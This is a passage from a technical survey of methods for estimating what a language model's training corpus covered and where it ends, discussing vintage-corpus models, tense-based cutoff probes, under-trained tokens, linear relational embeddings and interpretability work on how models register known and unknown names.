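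The shape of a curve is not enough to date a model's corpus, because a very different training history can produce a similar curve. SikuGPT2 began as a model of modern Chinese and was then trained further on an imperial library whose first set was completed in 1782. Its relative surprisal also starts to rise in the 1820s, with a post/pre ratio of 1.20.

### A corpus that ended two centuries early

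Vintage models are a useful test only if their corpora end where they are supposed to. Open collections of old Chinese books usually give no publication dates, and Liu's first corpus failed badly because its method assigned each book to the first dynasty named in the opening lines. The method matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty, so the corpus included his collected works.

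This corpus was meant to end in 1840, but only about 1.5% of it was Qing text, so in effect it ended in 1644. Modern material was scattered through it, and the name of the reign that began in 1875 appeared 2,633 times.

Lüshi-old, Liu's name for the model trained on this corpus, revealed the problem when it was given the Qing reign names in order, up to the reign that began in 1821. It ranked the first character of the next reign name, which dates from 1851, as the most probable continuation. After Liu rebuilt the corpus, the same character ranked 203rd.

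The other probes did not detect the contamination. On the annals, Lüshi-old had a post/pre ratio of 1.09, which did not reveal that its corpus contained works from after 1840. In another test, models chose a historical person's courtesy name (an additional name that educated people used) from four options.

| Model | Died before 1800 | Born 1840 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 82% | 35% |
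| Lüshi-old | 71% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 66% |

Lüshi-old's accuracy falls almost as low as that of the model with the cleaner corpus. On this evidence alone, an observer would probably conclude that neither model was trained on any late text. A model may learn a reign name from scattered late passages without learning much about the people of the period. Knowledge tests can therefore show that coverage is thin but miss the contamination completely.

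To repair the corpus, Liu used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to classify 9,643 books from their titles, categories, lengths and opening characters. Further rules removed books and paragraphs with signs of a later date. Liu then searched the remaining text for markers the rules had not used, and still found at least four books probably written after 1840 and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic. The four books make up only 0.05% of the corpus, but Liu had no total for the other kinds of late material, and none of the probes detected any of it.

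### TypewriterLM and Talkie-1930

English vintage models have an easier starting point because library catalogues give dates for scanned books. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700–1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and a corpus of 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

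Luo and colleagues tested both with 2,344 short descriptions of events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. They included the year in each description and measured surprisal in bits per byte. Their ratios look similar to Liu's but come from different text and a different calculation.

| Model | Test text | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio | Divided by a modern model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
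| Lüshi-1840 | Chinese annals | 0.958 | 1.326 | 1.38 | Yes |
| TypewriterLM | Wikipedia event descriptions | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 | No |
| Talkie-1930 | Wikipedia event descriptions | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikipedia event descriptions | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 | No |

The figure for Llama, a modern model, compares events before and after its 2023 cutoff, and only 38 events fall after it. It does not show how a modern model's surprisal changes at 1913 or 1930, so the decade-by-decade curve is more useful for that. On that curve, Llama's surprisal stays fairly flat and declines slightly for recent periods, so dividing by Llama's surprisal would probably not remove the rise in the vintage models' surprisal.

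Levine and colleagues ran a test with nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Talkie-1930's surprisal rose after its cutoff, most clearly in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They again did not divide its surprisal by a modern model's. The rise may have been delayed because events of the 1930s still involved familiar people and institutions, or because some text from after 1930 had leaked into the corpus.

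There was certainly some leakage. An earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The larger model's surprisal curve still rises, although Levine and colleagues report that the model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues traced one leak in TypewriterLM to the way libraries date periodicals. The model could reproduce the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. A likely source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The catalogue dated every volume by the series' first year, so later volumes passed the date filter.

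They also asked the models to recall events. Their strict rule counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some accurate detail that wasn't in the question. The better of TypewriterLM's two instruction-tuned versions recalled 6.2% of events from before its cutoff and 0.1% from after it. The 0.1% is weak evidence that the corpus contains no later text, because a model that recalls so few of the events its corpus should cover could have trained on a fair amount of later text and still fail nearly every question about it. Talkie-1930 is a stronger test case, since it recalled 34.5% of events from before its cutoff and 0.0% from after it, but the strict test also missed the leaks that its developers had found.

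### New words and new events

Descriptions of later events often contain words that did not exist before the cutoff. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, measured how surprising such words are to models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Kocur compared 14 terms from after 1918 with 14 older ones, each in its own sentence written in the style of the period. The largest model, with 349 million parameters, averaged 3.95 bits per byte on the later terms and 0.89 on the older ones. Bielik, a modern Polish model, averaged 1.26 and 1.39.

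The gap of about 3.1 bits persisted when Kocur replaced the later terms with 14 others that had not been used to filter the corpus, so deleting documents that contained the test words does not fully explain it. Surprise varied widely between terms, however. It was 8.17 bits per byte for NKWD, the abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, but only 0.73 for the Polish phrase for "Second World War", because each word in the phrase was ordinary in 1900.

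Surprisal can therefore be high for a new word but low for a new event described in old words. The event descriptions in the English tests mix the effects of new words and new events. Replacing new terms with older wording would help separate the two, though some modern events would be hard to describe that way.

The Polish corpus also needed extensive cleaning. Kocur removed 3,733 documents, including every one that mentioned Hitler, but later found that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the remaining text was, or might be, from after 1918. Most of the uncertainty came from translations and from authors who lived past that year. The model's writing does little to show where its training data ends. When prompted to complete a sentence about Poland joining the European Union, it supplied the year 1669.

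### Whether a model encodes its own cutoff

All the tests so far need an observer to compare scores across years, but a model could also have an internal estimate of when its corpus ends. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for one in verb tense. They gave base models the words "In 1960 there", varied the year, and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They estimated the cutoff as the first year for which the present and future forms together were more probable than the past forms.

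Across 13 base models, the tense method was off by an average of 0.85 years. Perplexity on Wikipedia revisions, the method from *Dated Data*, was off by 2.71 years. This comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which estimates the date of a model's Wikipedia text and may correctly find that most of it is old. For the five models trained on the Pile, the older method was off by only six months. The tense method also tends to give early dates, with eight estimates too early, one too late and four exact.

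The tense boundary follows the training data. In two OLMo2 models, the boundary moved from 2022 or earlier to 2023 or later when training switched to a newer collection of text. Counts of years and verb tenses in the two collections showed a similar shift.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses this information. They found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's hidden states, at the last token of the year, and replaced its value with the value from a prompt about another year. This reliably changed the tense of the predicted verb. The intervention gives good evidence of an internal signal related to the end of the corpus. But the signal concerns the date as a whole, so the model cannot use it to determine whether its corpus covers a particular person or event from before then.

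The year a model gives as the current year can change while its tense boundary stays the same. Across ten prompts, the base version of OLMo2-1B gave years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After instruction tuning, it consistently gave 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to the years in the tuning examples, the model gave 2223, but its tense boundary stayed at 2022. Telling a model the year at the start of a conversation also changed the stated year much more reliably than the tense boundary. In one specially tuned model, this produced the intended stated year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the intended tense boundary for 1.7%.

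A chatbot's statement about its own cutoff is therefore weak evidence about its corpus. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) compared such statements with the dates at which models' answers to 1,713 news questions became worse. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021 and OpenAI gave it as July 2024, but the drop in the model's answers came in September 2023. Developers' dates can also be too early, since they may leave out newer material from later stages of training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example of a model whose knowledge extended past the stated date, and warns that the difference may be as much as a few months.

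Many models had two drops in accuracy, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest may correspond to separate stages of training. But for 11 models from nine developers, the first drop fell on either 19 or 26 February 2023. It seems unlikely that so many developers finished a stage of training with data from the same fortnight. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text available to all the developers, would explain the coincidence better.

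## Traces of word and fact frequency inside the model

The frequency of words and facts in the training text leaves traces inside a model, which an observer can measure without relying on the model's answers to factual questions. One trace is in the numbers the model stores for each token. Another is in how it computes a fact about a person or place from the name.

### Tokens that the training text hardly used

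Developers usually build the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, before they train the model, often from a smaller and different collection of text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with very small units, repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, and adds each merged unit to the vocabulary. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's sample therefore gets its own token, even if the model's training corpus hardly contains it. GPT-4's vocabulary has a token for " davidjl", which the programmer Simon Willison tentatively traces to a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting.

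Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "TheNitromeFan", a username, and "TheNitrome", an intermediate token used to build it. The tokenizer completes the merge wherever it can, so the fragment rarely appears by itself. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to variable names and their parts, which came from a few large code collections.

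The model stores a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Most models have two per token. The input embedding represents the token when it occurs in the text, and the output embedding helps determine the token's probability of coming next. If a token never occurs in the training text, its input embedding stays near its small random starting values. It may instead shrink towards zero, because many developers use weight decay, which pulls a model's numbers slightly towards zero during training. Either way, the embedding's length, or norm, stays low.

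Output embeddings behave differently, because each training step lowers the probability of every token that did not come next. Tokens that never come next receive similar adjustments, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use both effects to find under-trained tokens. Their title refers to " SolidGoldMagikarp", a notorious example. For models with separate input embeddings, they rank tokens by norm. Other models use one set of embeddings for both purposes, and there the researchers average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders. If that average is u and a token's embedding is e, the token's score is the cosine distance

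1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖).

A score near zero means that the token points in the same direction as the unused ones.

They then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts that make an ordinary token easy to produce. One shows a device that repeats its input, one asks what the token means, and one repeats the token over and over. A token counts as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% in all three.

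Land and Bartolo checked the scores on OLMo v1.7, an open model whose token counts they could obtain. The scores tracked those counts across ten orders of magnitude. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 tokens with the lowest norms. The numbers for other models vary widely.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
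|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

A mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model explains much of this. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile. GPT-J was also trained on the Pile but uses GPT-2's tokenizer, while OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on a different corpus. GPT-J and OLMo have similar counts, both much higher than GPT-NeoX's, although the three models also differ in size. The mismatch can't explain the difference between the two Gemma models, which share a tokenizer. The smaller one may have had less training, or it may be worse at repeating strange strings.

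### A weak token is not a missing subject

Under-trained tokens are often called glitch tokens because of their effect on output. Land and Bartolo prompted commercial models to reformat a list of passwords without changing them. OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o replaced many of the under-trained strings in the list with others and then failed to distinguish the originals from the replacements, or produced repetitive output.

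The problem has persisted in newer models. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat a word in Cyrillic letters and got an unrelated word in Malayalam. An open model can help an observer find weak tokens in a closed one. Finke could not inspect GPT-5's embeddings, but used those of gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o.

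These failures are poor evidence that the corpus doesn't cover the subject the token refers to. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked an older OpenAI model about "TheNitrome", and it wrote about curry dishes. When they put a space before "Nitrome", the name of a game studio, the tokenizer produced different tokens and the model answered appropriately. The corpus had covered the studio, but mostly under another spelling.

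In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a program that replaces a glitch token with a sequence of better-trained tokens that spell the same text. For inputs containing glitch tokens, this raised accuracy on questions about entities from 43.7% to 69.3% across five models. The program does not change the models, so they must already have contained much of the information needed.

Tang and colleagues class 11.9% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, and 19.5% of the vocabulary of an older Mistral model as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed only about 0.2% for another version of Mistral, but they used a different test. Tang and colleagues require a model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and a model can fail to count the letters of a word that was common in its training text.

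A score that uses only the weights can also give an inflated count. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) uses output embeddings to mark 4.88% of the larger gpt-oss model's vocabulary as candidates. The cutoff is two standard deviations below the average score, which would mark a few percent of almost any vocabulary. The candidates include one well-known glitch token, but Miyashita has not tested the score against a labelled set of such tokens.

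The candidate tokens include many Chinese phrases from gambling spam. The tokenizer's sample presumably contained a lot of this spam, while the weak embeddings suggest that the model's training corpus contained little. OpenAI may have filtered it out after building the tokenizer. An auditor could use such tokens to look for material that a developer removed at that stage, though a few odd strings can't show how thorough the removal was.

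### Estimating frequency from the norm

A low norm can show that a token was almost unused, but it is harder to estimate how often a well-used token occurred. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, using the 256 single-byte tokens that many tokenizers keep for spelling out characters that have no token of their own. Thirteen byte values can't occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. In all four open models they examined, the tokens for those thirteen values had far lower norms than the tokens for bytes used in non-English characters.

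In some models, the norm stops rising with frequency for common tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, the norm rises with estimated frequency until a token makes up about one in 10,000 tokens, then falls. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same vocabulary, it starts falling at about one in 100,000. Estimates based on the norms of the non-English bytes were typically within a factor of about 4 of the comparison figures for the first model, but about 50 times too low for the second. The comparison figures are themselves uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues derived them from 540 megabytes of public text and guesses about the mixture of sources in each corpus.

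The method is least useful for some of the languages where coverage is likely to be thin. Qwen3.8's tokenizer splits characters that lack their own tokens into byte tokens, which make up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian text and 45% in Amharic text. Because the same 128 byte tokens also spell rare Chinese characters and emoji, their embeddings would appear well trained even if the corpus contained almost no Amharic.

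### A linear path from a musician to an instrument

Token frequency is also a crude guide to how often a fact appears in the training data. "Miles", "Davis" and "trumpet" are all common words, and a corpus could contain each thousands of times without connecting the musician to the instrument. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a trace inside the model of how often a fact's subject and object occur together.

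They used a method from Hernandez and colleagues called a linear relational embedding. The model receives a few completed examples, such as "Cat Stevens plays the guitar", followed by "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the hidden state at the end of the prompt in the last layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many layers of complicated computation lie between the two. The method replaces them with a single linear formula:

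o ≈ Ws + b.

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. If the formula works, the model gets from musician to instrument in roughly the same way each time.

To find W, the researchers calculate a Jacobian for each of eight example musicians. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly. W is the average of the eight Jacobians. To find b, they subtract the Jacobian times s from o for each example and average the results.

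This invented example uses single numbers in place of vectors. Suppose that for Cat Stevens s is 4, o is 6.8 and the slope is 0.9, so the remainder is 6.8 − 0.9 × 4 = 3.2. For John Coltrane, s is 2, o is 5 and the slope is 1.1, so the remainder is 5 − 1.1 × 2 = 2.8. The average slope is 1 and the average remainder is 3, which gives the formula o ≈ s + 3. If s is 3 for Miles Davis, the formula predicts an o of 6.

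Merullo and colleagues then test the formula in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the formula's o leads to the same predicted token as the model's own. In this example, it should lead to "trumpet". Causality is the share of cases in which the researchers can use the formula to swap one object for another. To make Miles Davis play the guitar, they work backwards through W to find how s would have to change:

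change in s = W⁻¹(o for guitar − o for trumpet).

W⁻¹ is an approximate inverse of W. If o is 6.8 for guitar and 6 for trumpet, s has to rise by 0.8. The researchers add this change to the hidden state for "Miles Davis", run the model's real layers from there, and check whether the answer becomes "guitar".

Causality is the main measure because faithfulness can be misleadingly high early in training, when a model may predict the same token for nearly every prompt.

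### Thresholds for whole relations

The data cover 25 kinds of factual relation, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. The researchers dropped one relation from the analysis because Antarctica was the answer to 74% of its questions. They tested GPT-J, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, including copies of the OLMo models saved at eight points in training.

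The counts for the OLMo models come from reconstructed training sequences and measure how often the subject and object of a fact occurred in the same sequence. A sequence that mentions Miles Davis and a trumpet is counted even if it doesn't state that he played it. The counts for GPT-J come from a search index of the Pile, which counts co-occurrences in whole documents and gives slightly higher numbers.

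Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and objects occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of subjects alone and 0.59 for objects alone. This is good evidence that the trace reflects the pairing and not just how often each name appears.

Causality averaged above 0.9 once the average pair in a relation had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. When the pairs appeared during training seemed to matter little, because relations above the threshold usually had high causality even in the earliest saved copies, after 41 billion of about 2 trillion training tokens. The smallest model needed the most examples, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish that size has an effect.

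These thresholds apply to averages over a whole relation, so they can't be used to work out how many texts a model needs to learn one fact. A relation can pass the threshold because of a few famous pairs and still include many rare ones. A model can also answer questions correctly without a strong linear trace, so a weak trace does not show that the model lacks the facts. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, although causality was only 44% and stars and their constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average.

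How well a linear formula fits a relation may depend on the relation's type as well as its frequency. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that linear formulas fit almost perfectly when each word has one partner, as with a verb and its past tense, but fit worse when a word has several. That study used other kinds of model and compared word vectors directly, so the result may not carry over. If it does, a relation such as a company's products could look weak however much text the corpus contains about it. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) cites evidence that the fit also depends on the layer and on the prompt's wording of the relation.

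### Predicting word counts in another model's corpus

Merullo and colleagues then tried the reverse, predicting frequency from the linear measures. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on measurements from OLMo-7B. Its inputs were faithfulness, causality, stricter or more detailed versions of both, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the model's accuracy. The forest predicted either how often the object of a fact, such as "trumpet", occurred in the corpus or how often the subject and object occurred together.

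For relations left out of the fitting, estimates of object counts were off by an average of 2.1 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about eight. Without the linear measures, the average error was 4.2, or a factor of about 67.

The more useful test for an auditor applied the regression to a model whose training data had not been used to fit it. The researchers fitted the regression on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, then did the reverse, adjusting for the total amount of training text. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. They compared the regression with two baselines, one that used only answer probabilities and accuracy, and one that always guessed the average frequency from the fitting data.

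| Predicted count | Tested on | With linear measures | Probability and accuracy only | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject with object | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject with object | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The result in the first row is the most encouraging, with a success rate twice that of guessing the average. The advantage is much smaller when OLMo-7B is the unfamiliar model, and each figure has a spread of 7 to 17 percentage points. Predictions for pairs succeed more often only because most pair counts are close to the average, and for OLMo-7B the linear measures barely improve on guessing that average. This is a serious limitation for measuring coverage, because the number of texts that mention "trumpet" matters less than the number that mention it together with Miles Davis.

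Individual predictions can be far off. For GPT-J, the regression estimated that "Australia" occurred 3.0 million times, fairly close to the true count of 3.6 million, but it estimated 974,550 occurrences for the constellation Boötes, which occurred 2,817 times. For "Princess Diana", it estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, although the true count was 27,094 in both cases.

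### What an auditor can learn

Both methods require access to a model's weights, although the first can extend to some closed models that share a tokenizer with an open one. An auditor can use weak embeddings to list strings that the training text probably lacked. An auditor who already knows the correct facts and has enough examples of the same relation can use linear relations to roughly estimate how common a term was. Merullo and colleagues suggest using their method to check whether a developer trained a model on particular material, such as Java code, but they have not tested this and advise against drawing strong conclusions from the method alone.

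The linear trace is clearest for relations whose subjects and objects occur together a thousand times or more. Questions about coverage usually concern much rarer facts. Nothing in these results suggests that the method could distinguish a corpus with three documents about the chemist Ellen Gleditsch's birthplace from a corpus with none. Averaging over many chemists might reveal that a corpus contains little about their birthplaces as a group, but researchers would need to check that against a corpus they can search.

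### Whether the model uses frequency

Merullo and colleagues show that an observer can estimate frequency from the model, but not that the model uses an estimate of its own. The researchers calculate the causality score by computing Jacobians, making many swaps and averaging the results over a relation. The model never calculates this score, and when GPT-J completes a sentence about Miles Davis, it has no access to the results of swaps on other musicians.

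The swaps change which instrument the model names. This shows that the hidden state for "Miles Davis" influences the answer, but the swaps would have this effect even if the model had no internal record of how often the name occurred. Testing for such a record would require an intervention that changes the trace of frequency without changing the instrument. Research on how models register familiar names comes closer to this test.

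The results do not prove that frequency causes the linear relations, either. Because of the cost, Merullo and colleagues did not train models on corpora that differed only in how often certain pairs occurred. Frequent relations may also be simpler or more consistently worded.

Frequency probably affects the model's computation in one limited way. Land and Bartolo suggest that because the output embeddings of unused tokens share a direction, a model can give all those tokens a very low probability at once. This would help it avoid producing tokens that were never correct in training, but it would not help it recognise such a token in a question. GPT-5 replaced the Cyrillic word with a Malayalam one instead of replying that it did not recognise the string.

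## How a model registers whether it knows a name

A trace of how common a name is matters more if the model uses it in later computation. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that models use a closely related signal. They located directions in a model's hidden states that respond differently to names the model can and can't recall facts about. Strengthening or weakening these directions changed whether the model answered questions about the names.

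### Finding the signal with a sparse autoencoder

A single number in a hidden state rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, because the model represents more properties than it has numbers and spreads each property over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b.

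Here x is the hidden state and b is a constant. Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as x, and each a is the amount of that direction in x. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce both the error of the approximation and the number of a's above zero. For "Michael Jordan", nearly every a would be zero, and the few others might belong to directions for basketball, Chicago and American first names. Researchers infer each direction's meaning after training from the texts that make it active, meaning that its a is above zero.

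Ferrando and colleagues took ready-made dictionaries of directions for Google's Gemma 2 models and searched them for directions that matched their labels, rather than fitting a direction to the labels as a probe does. Some of the thousands of directions will match by luck, so the researchers set aside 40% of the names for testing.

The names belonged to basketball players, films, cities and songs in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each name, the model completed sentences about attributes such as a player's birthplace. The researchers called a name known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess or a poor choice of attributes can put a name in the wrong group. The labels also reflect what the model could answer, which may differ from what its training data contained.

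The researchers then scored how well each direction separated unknown names from known ones, by taking the share of unknown names that activate it and subtracting the share of known names that do. A direction active on 85% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.80 for players. To find a general signal, they ranked directions by their lowest score across the four types of name, and excluded any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. They found directions for known names the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best directions of both kinds were in the middle layers, and the researchers found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

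In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best unknown-name direction is active on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (a Beatles song). Both words in the song title are ordinary, so the direction must respond to more than rare tokens. In a closer test of training data coverage, the researchers tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' cutoff. The unknown-name directions were active more often on these titles, and the known-name directions less often. However, a new song can share its title with an old one, and the researchers concede that some titles may have been in the training data.

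### Making a model decline or invent

To test whether the model uses the signal, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of either the known-name or the unknown-name direction to the hidden state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. They used the instruction-tuned version of the 2-billion-parameter model and 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model declined some of the questions, and adding the unknown-name direction made it decline nearly all of them. In one example, it also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made the model decline slightly less often than it did unmodified. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer with the known-name direction added.

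The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, and vectors that large might produce behaviour that never arises in ordinary use. The researchers avoided this problem in a second test by editing the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction. The model then declined to answer far less often, which is better evidence that it normally relies on the direction. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama.

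The dictionaries came from the base model, but the directions affected the instruct-tuned one. The signal must therefore form while the model learns to predict text, and later training apparently connects it to phrases such as "I don't have access to that information". This fits part of what Chen and colleagues concluded from their Classical Chinese model. A base model can have an internal signal for names it can't recall facts about, even if its output doesn't indicate this.

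Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism to attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. When a model recalls a fact about a person, early heads combine the parts of the name at its last token, and later heads copy the relevant attribute from there to the position where the answer begins. Two of these later heads attended much more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. So the signal seems to influence how much the model retrieves about a name as well as whether it answers.

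Steering had less effect on what the model wrote about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted its answer only slightly in the expected direction.

### A default of declining to answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced parts of the model with 30 million features, which resemble a sparse autoencoder's directions, and graphed which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt. They then tested the graph by changing the same features in the original model.

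One example is Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When Claude continues plain text, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. The graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates whatever the question. A group of "unknown name" features strengthens the "can't answer" features and also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears.

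The model answers when something suppresses this default. Features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified".

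Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, although adding a similar direction had that effect in the smaller Gemma model. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from these.

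The circuit can also misfire without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

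The model had evidently linked Karpathy with deep learning, so it had some information about him but not the title of a paper. Features that depend mostly on the name could not reflect that difference. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes such misfires to recognising a name without knowing anything else about the person, which is not quite right in this case.

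### Estimating accuracy from the name alone

The directions in Gemma sort names into two groups, but coverage is a matter of degree. Gottesman and Geva trained a probe called KEEN to predict what share of questions about a person or thing a model would answer correctly (*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, 2024).

KEEN uses a fixed prompt, "This document describes", followed by the name. It takes the hidden states at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, rescales each number to lie between 0 and 1, and averages the three lists into a single list z. The score is

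1 / (1 + e^(−θ·z)),

where θ·z is a weighted sum of the numbers in z. A weighted sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a weighted sum of 1 gives 0.73. Training chooses the weights to bring the scores close to the model's measured accuracy. One of the models, Pythia 12B, answered two-thirds of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so its target for his name was 0.67.

Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 subjects with an average of 5.3 questions each, and tested the probes on subjects they had left out of training. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy for KEEN and three baselines. One baseline is the subject's Wikipedia page views, and the other two are probes that use the output of a single component in the last layer.

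| Model | Page views | Fully connected output | Attention output | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Squaring these correlations shows that KEEN accounts for between a third and nearly half of the variation in accuracy. Some of the rest must be noise, because five questions give only a rough measure of what a model knows about someone.

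The popularity baseline could be stronger. Page views range over many orders of magnitude, so a simple correlation with the raw count depends heavily on a few very famous subjects. In a separate test, KEEN predicted how many claims in a model-written biography would be correct, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. For Vicuna, the correlation was 0.66 for KEEN and 0.37 for raw page views, but popularity reached 0.65 when Gottesman and Geva used a logarithm of the page views with a threshold. They report that KEEN remained better in every other comparison.

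KEEN may also predict accuracy partly from the kind of subject. Gottesman and Geva built a more interpretable version, in which tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the score, while word fragments and abbreviations lowered it. They think the first group indicates areas where the model's knowledge is concentrated. But if questions about football clubs are easier to guess than questions about novels, a probe could predict accuracy better by recognising that a subject is a football club, regardless of what the corpus contained about that club.

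Gottesman and Geva provide the most useful result for coverage by changing what a model was trained on. For each of 20 subjects, they trained a copy of LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. The model's accuracy on these subjects rose by an average of 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18, even though they did not retrain the probe. Training on text about a subject therefore raises its score, at least when the training is recent.

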